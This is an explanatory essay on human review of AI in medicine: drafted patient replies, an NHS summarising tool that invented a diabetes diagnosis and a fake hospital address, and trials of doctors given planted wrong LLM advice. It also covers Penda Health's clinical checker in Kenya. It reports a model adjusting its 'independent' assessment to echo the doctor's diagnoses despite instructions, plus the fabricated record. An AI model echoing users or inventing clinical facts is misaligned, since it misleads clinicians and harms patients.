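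The newer field studies came out in 2025 but cover 2023 and 2024. In Groningen, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages over 16 weeks and began from the model's draft in 58% of them. In most of those, they deleted nearly all of the draft, so only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a meaningful part of the model's text. Use varied between departments that shared the same prompts, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics (where there were only 27 messages).

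The drafts did not save the Groningen doctors significant time. Those who kept a good part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per message, against 157 for those who started from a blank reply. The first group spent less time writing (74 seconds against 88) but more time before they began (53 seconds against 34), presumably because they had more to read. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words against 34.

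At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers studied more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff started from the software's draft in 19.4% of cases and took a median of 331 seconds when they did, compared with 355 when they didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), reports that the software drafted answers to every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

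This makes the saving very small. If 100 messages arrive, 20 get a reply and staff start four of those replies from a draft, saving 24 seconds each time, the total saving is 96 seconds, or about one second for each draft the software wrote. Staff lose time overall if they spend longer than that looking at each unused draft. The researchers estimated that reading a draft increases the time spent on a message by 135% compared with reading the patient's words alone, TechTarget reports. They recommend drafting replies only where a draft is likely to help.

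AI drafts can help clinicians without saving them time. In one of the deployments Hu and colleagues reviewed, reply times stayed the same but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Editing a mediocre draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch.

Better drafts do not necessarily save time either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic diseases. They changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and rated its quality close to their own, but did not report a significant time saving. They were responsible for every sentence, so they had to read even the text they left unchanged. A clinic that sees a large time saving should therefore check whether its doctors are still reading the drafts.

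Most of these results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split replies into sentences and used a trained model to match each draft's content with an expert clinician's reply to the same message. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. Without special guidance, three small models that a hospital could run itself averaged 0.07 precision and 0.26 recall on real messages. Fine-tuning on 144,000 past conversations raised precision to 0.15 but cut recall to 0.16.

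Those scores somewhat exaggerate the problem, because two good doctors also write different replies. The method estimates edits but doesn't measure how long they take. The more useful finding is that the models had particular trouble asking patients for further information. In the ketoacidosis case, a doctor would want to know whether the child was unusually thirsty or breathing fast. A draft without such questions makes it easier for the doctor to end the conversation too soon.

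Changing the model and the material it receives can improve the drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, whose records software Groningen also uses, with drafts from two systems that a hospital managed itself. For 51 selected messages, clinicians rated the hospital's drafts higher and expected to edit them less. The difference was largest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness. Some clinical recommendations still worried the raters, who reviewed the drafts outside daily practice and had more reason than usual to look for faults.

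### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In July 2025 Fortune reported on a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. Annie, a program made by Anima Health, had written a summary for his general practice that listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, along with medicines and doses. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis at about that time, but the summary did not mention it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) gives enough detail to trace the error step by step.

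1. Annie produced the summary. It attributed the underlying document to a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with an invented postcode. A deterministic rule that compared the hospital's name with a list of real hospitals would have rejected it before anyone had to read it.
2. A medical summariser, whose job is to condense incoming documents for the record, read the text and spotted the mistake. The human check worked at this point.
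3. The summariser began a corrected version, was distracted and saved the original by accident. The software could have discarded the original once the corrections began, or displayed the diagnoses about to enter the record and asked for confirmation.
4. The false diagnosis entered the man's record. The practice could have required a second person to confirm any new long-term disease, or a supporting blood test.
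5. An invitation to screening followed, presumably because of the record. The invitation process could have looked for a second sign of diabetes, such as a prescription.
6. The man took the letter for a clerical error. The next day he had a routine blood test, and a nurse there questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

The last step depended a good deal on luck, since he already had the appointment. He was also young and knew his own history. An NHS worker told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not have noticed. An unneeded eye test does little harm, but a false heart diagnosis could mislead a doctor in an emergency.

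A representative of the health service called the case a "one-off case of human error" and said that a person reviews every document before it is filed. This is accurate but incomplete. The reviewer did not show automation bias, and telling staff to read more carefully would not have prevented the error, because the weak point was the save button.

Annie was registered as a Class I device, the low-risk class. Tools in this class depend on a clinician reviewing the output before it enters the record, but the staff who summarise records in British practices are often not clinicians. If care decisions rely on a tool's output, British rules may put it in Class 2a, which has stricter controls. Anima was seeking Class 2a registration when Nolan wrote, and it did not answer her questions about the incident.

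### Radiology reports

Older image software highlights a spot and leaves the radiologist to judge it and write it up. Newer tools process the whole image and draft many of the findings (Palmer, 2026). The FDA has given two of them, both for chest X-rays, a Breakthrough Device designation. In March 2026 it designated Cognita Chest X-Ray, from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. In June it designated First Read, which Aidoc builds on its own foundation model (Aidoc, 2026).

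The Breakthrough programme is for devices that might diagnose or treat serious conditions more effectively. It gives companies prioritised contact with the FDA while they develop a device and seek authorisation. As Mondaq stresses, designation does not mean the FDA has cleared or approved the device for sale. The FDA grants designation based on the device's potential, so designation is not a finding that the drafts are accurate or that radiologists catch the errors in them.

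The published performance figures for Cognita come from the company's internal validation. AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation* reports that radiologists who used it improved their detection of certain findings by 16% to 65% and interpreted images 18% more efficiently on average. The detection figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 65% improvement could mean finding 99 of 100 abnormalities instead of 60, or about 10 instead of 6. If 18% more efficient means 18% more images per hour, a one-minute reading would be about nine seconds shorter.

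These figures do not count the draft errors that radiologists signed or the correct findings they changed to wrong ones. Aidoc acknowledges both errors and automation bias in generative reporting and relies on the radiologist's final approval (Hall, 2026). The study of drafted impressions that Nina Kottler described to the FDA's committee did count errors before and after review, and most were gone after review. But an impression summarises findings already in the report, whereas a tool that drafts the findings gives the radiologist an answer before she has written her own.

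Radiologists do follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, each with a suggested category from what they believed was a new AI product. The most experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestion was a single category, so the result may not carry over to a drafted report. A fluent full-page draft could be more persuasive, or it could give the radiologist more chances to notice an error. A study could test this by having the same radiologists read the same X-rays with and without drafts, including some deliberately wrong drafts, and recording their time and errors.

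### Changing the screen

Hospitals and manufacturers could change how clinicians review drafts. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, suggest highlighting critical passages such as medicine names so that doctors remember to verify them. Drafts could also link each statement to the passage in the record or guideline that supports it. The table shows how these two remedies would have handled the errors described above, based on judgment rather than measurement.

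| Error | Links to the source | Highlighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt medicine | Likely to help, if linked to the medication list | Likely to help |
| Outdated vaccine advice | Likely to help, if linked to current guidance | May help, if the software marks vaccine advice |
| Understated risk of a blood clot | May help, if linked to the patient's own words | May help |
| Ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Little help | Little help |
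| Invented diabetes diagnosis | Likely to help, since no real letter supports it | May help, but the reviewer had already noticed |

Both remedies are weakest against omissions, because software cannot link or highlight a missing sentence. Biro and Ratwani also tested two AI scribes on 11 scripted consultations and found 127 errors across 44 draft notes. Omissions were the most common type.

A second model could look for what a draft leaves out. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a checker at Stanford that compares each draft with up to five similar messages and the replies clinicians sent. They tested it on 100 drafts, chosen partly because an automated check had flagged them, so the sample does not show how common errors are. A physician assigned 102 specific error labels to these drafts. The checker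 matched 59 of them, missed 43 and raised 75 that the physician had not, so more than half of its warnings were false by the physician's standard. Doctors who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss its warnings, and may also trust unmarked text more than they should.

Forced edits seem less promising. Groningen's ban on one-click sending is a mild version that at least makes the doctor open the reply. But many doctors in Biro's study edited faulty drafts without correcting the error, so requiring a change would mostly lead to superficial edits, such as a reworded greeting. It would be better to make doctors answer a specific question before they see the draft, such as what is the most serious condition that could explain the symptoms. That might have helped in the ketoacidosis case, but it would use up the time the draft was supposed to save.

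How doctors edit drafts also matters. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft directly or telling the model what to change. Giving instructions took less effort than editing directly, but it was less precise and introduced errors. When the model rewrites a draft, the doctor has a new text to check, so software that allows this should at least show what has changed.

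Sampling audits, in which a clinician later rereads some of the approved texts, come too late for the patient concerned, but they can show how well review works, especially if the clinic plants known errors in the drafts. Biro and Ratwani put a primary care doctor's load at nearly 50 messages a day. At that rate, one planted error per hundred drafts would give each doctor about 20 in two months, enough to roughly distinguish a doctor who catches a third of them from one who catches two thirds. The software would have to stop any reply with a planted error from being sent if the doctor approved it, and show her the mistake while she still remembered the message.

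## Doctors given wrong advice: trials of whether human review corrects the model

A doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis has more information for judging its output than one who checks a drafted reply, because she has read the case and often has her own answer to compare with the model's. Researchers can then measure how often she rejects wrong advice and how often she rejects good advice.

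### Planted errors in Lahore

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, led a randomised trial of how doctors respond to wrong advice. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, covers 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

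Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with access to the usual references and to recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the 44 doctors could see the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, explains that Qazi generated the randomisation list with software and that the graders did not know which group a doctor belonged to. The protocol lists an enrolment of 50, six more than the results cover.

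Three physicians marked the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9% and those given partly flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider for the doctor's top diagnosis, where the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

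These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, where flawed advice lowered the average score by about 28 points.

The talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026) describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians", but the preprint's control group received assistance, all of it sound. The trial therefore cannot show that flawed advice is worse than none, because some of the gap comes from the benefit of sound advice that the other doctors missed out on.

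That help may have been substantial. In an earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 doctors had received training, and Qazi reports an improvement of 27.5 points. If sound advice raised scores by as much in the later trial, doctors given a flawed recommendation scored about as well as they would have without one. This comparison is rough because the two trials had different participants.

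### Doctors who question the model themselves

Qazi's team controlled the advice doctors received, whereas in the best-known earlier trial doctors could ask the model whatever they liked. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes that trial, run at the end of 2023, in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. The researchers also ran the cases through GPT-4 three times with a prompt they had refined, and the model's median score was 92%.

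GPT-4 is now an old model, but that result prompted several follow-up trials. The same group's next trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested patient management. Ninety-two physicians worked through five cases in which new information arrived in stages. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). Those with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so the doctors using it did about as well as the model but not measurably better. The interval for that comparison was wide, from 9 points worse than the model to 7 points better.

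Doctors in the management trial scored higher with the model, but the markers gave credit for good answers and deducted nothing for bad ones. The markers rated potential harm separately, and judged that 7.7% of answers with the model and 7.5% of those without it could cause severe harm.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the six diagnostic cases from 2024. They wrote a system prompt that made GPT-4 present its own assessment alongside the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors who took part, those who read the model's assessment before giving their own averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before consulting the model and 82% afterwards. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group of assisted doctors.

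Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement since 2024 to the system's design, because GPT-4's score on its own had barely changed. That is plausible, but far fewer of their participants were new to generative AI.

Doctors with a language model outperform doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, according to a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the study design and the type of case, and the risk of bias, including from unpublished results, is substantial. However, the assisted doctors did not outperform the model alone in any of these three American trials.

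### Why a model can outscore the doctor using it

Goh and colleagues suspect that the prompts explain the difference. Their own prompt set out the task and included the whole case, while the doctors had no training in prompting. A doctor who types "causes of fever and purple rash" gives the model much less information than one who pastes in the full history. Everett's participants had to paste in the full case, which may be one reason they did better.

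The marking may also favour the model. The 2024 rubric awards points for each plausible diagnosis, for the evidence on each and for up to three next steps. This rewards thorough answers, which a language model can produce without fatigue. In the management trial, longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the doctors' gain from 6.5 points to 3.7.

Doctors can also receive the right answer and turn it down. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded the answers of 46 physicians who treat skin conditions, before and after advice from a system called CORA. CORA is built on the open model Llama-4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, and after each answer saw CORA's choice and could change their own. Their accuracy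 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%.

In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctor switched to the right answer in 110 of these and kept the wrong one in 61. In another 48, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17. The doctors made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, although the term "automation bias" might suggest the opposite.

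When a doctor and the model disagree, letting the doctor decide can improve on the model's accuracy only if she has some way of recognising its mistakes. In Chanda's study, when exactly one of them was right, it was the model in 171 of 219 cases (78%). A doctor who could not tell when the model was wrong would have done better to defer to it every time.

This is weaker support for removing the doctor than it may seem. Goh and colleagues caution against reading their results as a case for autonomous diagnosis, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each vignette. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and may know something that was never entered into the model. The rule also has purposes other than accuracy, such as keeping a person accountable for the decision.

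### Estimating how many errors doctors repair

Chanda reports enough counts to calculate both rates in the formula for accuracy after review. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was right in 31 of them, so r, the share of errors put right, is 0.34. CORA was right in 644 decisions, and the doctor's final answer was wrong in 67 of them, so o, the share of correct outputs spoiled, is 0.10. At these rates, review raises accuracy only if the model is right less than 76% of the time.

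All 31 repaired errors were on questions that the doctor had answered correctly before seeing the advice. In the 44 decisions where the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, no doctor reached the right answer. The doctors' own knowledge therefore limited r to at most 48 in 92, or 52%, and CORA's advice reduced it from that maximum to 34%.

The Lahore trial gives only rough estimates of o and r. Doctors given sound advice scored 90.5% for their top diagnosis, which suggests that o was about 0.1. If the group given some flawed advice did equally well on its three cases with sound advice, its overall average of 76.1% implies a score of about 62% on the cases with flawed advice, so r would be about 0.6. These percentages are shares of marks rather than of cases. The best diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, according to the registry entry on MedPath. The estimate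 of r is probably also too high, because about 30% of the participants did not consult the model and so had no wrong advice to reject.

| Study | Share of wrong outputs put right (r) | Share of correct outputs spoiled (o) |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty doctors checking drafted replies | about 0.33 | no estimate |
| Chanda and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Lahore trial | about 0.6, in marks | about 0.1, in marks |
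| Both trials by Goh's group | no estimate | no estimate |
| Everett and colleagues | no estimate | no estimate |

Goh's and Everett's teams published average scores without matching each doctor's answers to the model's, so neither rate can be worked out. Everett's team did report that after doctors consulted the model, their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Some of those falls may have followed good advice that the doctor misunderstood.

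A stronger model would make this kind of review harder to justify. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of dermatology questions correctly. If doctors treated its advice as they did the weaker model's, their final accuracy would be about 86%. They would probably trust GPT-5 more, so they would overturn fewer of its correct answers but also be less likely to notice its mistakes.

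### What has been tried against automation bias

Doctors who write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's advice at least know when the model disagrees with them. All of Chanda's participants did this, and they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the model was wrong. Everett and colleagues randomised whether doctors answered before or after seeing the model's assessment and found no significant difference in overall scores. However, doctors who saw the assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps.

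One possible reason, Everett's team found, is that the model also adjusts its answers to the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases where the model went first and 48% of those where it could read the doctor's answer, even though the system prompt included an instruction to disregard that answer. An assessment that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is of little use as a second opinion, and the software could avoid this by having the model finish its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

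In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correctly in 29 and wrongly in 38. The paper reports the 38 wrong switches as an automation bias rate of about 7%. This rate doesn't measure how often experts followed wrong advice, because the denominator includes all the assessments in which the AI gave no wrong advice. In Chanda's study, doctors gave up 17 right answers, which is 2% of all decisions but more than a third of the cases where wrong advice could mislead them.

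Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot bad AI recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations did not significantly offset the loss, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

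In Chanda's study, doctors rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer before making their final choice. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors who saw no support in the citations kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions, compared with 8 of 23 for doctors who thought at least one citation supported CORA. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing the answer, and a busy reader may not notice.

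This finding counts against the earlier suggestion that drafting software should link each statement to its source, at least where the doctor has to judge whether a page of guidance applies. It comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so harder questions may explain part of it. Chanda and colleagues suggest marking whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, which would require software that can distinguish the two.

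The most encouraging result comes from a 2026 trial of confidence displays, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Doctors shown this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (1.4 to 13.9).

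That is about half the loss in the Lahore trial of 2025, and the measure takes little of the doctor's time. The trial does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to catch, because the researchers inserted them into advice that might otherwise have been sound. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, which would produce a green light. The next trial should use errors that the advising model made itself.

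Everett's team reminded participants that the system's output could contain errors or gaps, but some doctors' scores still fell after they read the output. None of these trials compared doctors who were warned with doctors who were not, so the effect of a warning alone is unknown.

The doctors in the 2025 Lahore trial had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points. Untrained doctors might have lost more, but the trial included none. In a talk, Qazi credited "AI literacy" training with the 27.5-point improvement in the earlier trial. All the doctors in that trial had been trained, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the model.

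Clinical experience is not a reliable substitute for training. In Everett's trial, years in practice made no significant difference to scores. In the mammography experiment described earlier, experience reduced the influence of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

### What written cases leave out

Misdiagnosing a vignette does not harm a patient or expose the doctor to a lawsuit. Doctors might take more care over a real patient, or less if others are waiting. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave in to wrong advice, but their estimates were further off when they did so under pressure.

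A vignette also supplies the relevant information, which a doctor would normally have to find out first. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a more realistic test, in which a voice-based system made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient. This study also found signs of over-reliance. In real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* detected no systematic change in doctors' notes when a chatbot had assisted, but similar notes do not show that doctors would have caught a wrong suggestion.

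The planted errors were also far more frequent than those of most products a hospital would consider buying. In Lahore, half the recommendations were wrong for the affected group. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. If each flawed recommendation causes a loss of 28 points, reducing the share of flawed recommendations from half to one in twenty cuts the average loss from 14 points to 1.4, which the benefit of the sound advice could easily outweigh. But the loss per flawed recommendation could exceed 28 points if doctors who rarely meet an error begin to skim.

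## An advisory checker in working clinics: Penda Health in Kenya

AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health in Nairobi, has a model check the clinician's work, whereas in the arrangements described so far a clinician checks the model's. The clinician examines the patient, writes the record and decides on treatment, while the model reads the record in the background and alerts the clinician if it detects a problem. If the clinician dismisses the alert, the patient gets the care the clinician had planned.

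Penda runs 16 primary care clinics. Most patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe independently after three years of training and a supervised internship year. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one officer, Vyonne Njeri, whose team may see five or six patients an hour. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until an alert flagged his raised heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

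### When the check runs and what the clinician can ignore

Penda's first checker, in 2019–20, used deterministic rules to remind staff of guidelines for some common conditions. Together with other quality work, it raised adherence to those guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but it could not cover the variety of cases in primary care. In February 2024, Penda added a button that sent the patient's record to a language model for comment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often skipped the button when a case looked familiar, so a check on request misses cases in which a clinician is confident but wrong.

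The current version, from January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

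- Green appears as a tick and needs no response.
- Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red opens a pop-up that she must view and acknowledge before continuing. She can then change the record, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of a half-written note, which could produce another red alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

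The system prompt determines what counts as serious by defining each colour and giving examples. Missing vital signs, for instance, trigger a red alert. Penda relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history because acting on every alert would have required much longer notes. Even so, at the start of the 2025 study, the first response in at least one category was red in about 45% of visits. At five or six patients an hour, that means two or three compulsory pop-ups an hour, which is a lot for a tool meant to interrupt only when necessary.

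### Fewer errors in the records

Penda and OpenAI studied the tool in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and the analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The physicians scored each record from 1 to 5 in four categories, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

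The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

| Category | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
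| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Even when clinicians had the tool, physicians who reviewed the records judged that about half of all visits had a treatment error. Their ratings were not very consistent. When two physicians rated the same record, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

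The earlier formula for accuracy after review also applies when the model reviews the clinician's work. Here a is the clinician's accuracy, and r is the share of the clinician's errors that the clinician corrects because of the model's review. For treatment, r was about 0.13 if the tool never led clinicians to replace a correct treatment with a wrong one. If it did so for 5% of correct treatments, r would need to be about 0.17 to give the same result. Neither figure separates errors the model missed from errors it flagged but the clinician didn't correct.

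The raters saw only the record, which is a more serious problem. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters against 490 for those without it. A clinician who asked about a symptom but did not write down the answer might be marked as making an error. If the tool led the clinician to record the answer, the apparent error would disappear without any change in the patient's care. This could explain part of the improvement in history-taking, the largest of the four. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in inappropriate prescriptions that the raters found.

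OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Many of the paper's authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Blinding the raters limits how much these interests could affect individual scores, but the companies still chose what to measure and how to present the results.

### Red alerts before and after coaching

The software also ran silently for clinicians without the tool, logging the alerts they would have seen. This let Penda compare how often visits in each group ended with a red response unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first the two rates were similar, at 35% to 40%, so the warnings had little effect on what clinicians did.

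Some clinicians may not have seen the warnings in time. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that heavy traffic had slowed the tool's responses, so engineers rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda coached them to type during the visit, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate ranked against their peers'.

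The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, when the interval included no effect, and 12.7% in the main period. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. The intervals for the two periods overlap. The coaching also coincided with the technical fixes, so the study cannot separate their effects. Despite the coaching, the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

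An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died before the alerts worked reliably. The tool had issued several red alerts advising the clinician to give oxygen and reassess the child's breathing, but Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software logged red alerts but did not display them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

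I would be cautious about using the left-in-red rate as a measure of safety. A clinician can clear an alert by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence that meets the model's criteria. Ranking clinicians by this rate encourages both. It also pressures those who have good reason to disagree with an alert, because they can still ignore it but doing so counts against them.

The colours were related to the error rate for diagnosis and treatment. The raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the final response on diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For treatment the figures were 68%, 54% and 34%. For investigations, colour made no significant difference to the error rate. The clinician's freedom to overrule the tool offers no protection against the errors the raters found in treatments with a green tick, because the tool gave no warning in those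 cases.

### What happened to patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported on a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients had follow-up data. How patients feel may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

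A randomised trial followed almost at once, from 22 April to 16 July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases.

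Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public reports a "23% decrease" in treatment failures, which comes from this adjusted ratio. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

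The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more.

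The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. In hindsight this was optimistic, because a tool that prevents about one treatment error in eight would be unlikely to halve treatment failures, even if every failure came from such an error. Bilal Mateen, a co-author at PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

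The trial confirmed that the tool improves records. The physicians were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the particular decisions they examined, such as antibiotics for fever or the diagnosis of high blood pressure, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

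The control group may also have learned from the tool. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so if Penda reassigned clinical officers between groups, some in the control group had just spent 11 weeks receiving alerts. In the earlier study, the share of visits that began with a red response fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they learned to avoid some alerts.

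This trial was more independent than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

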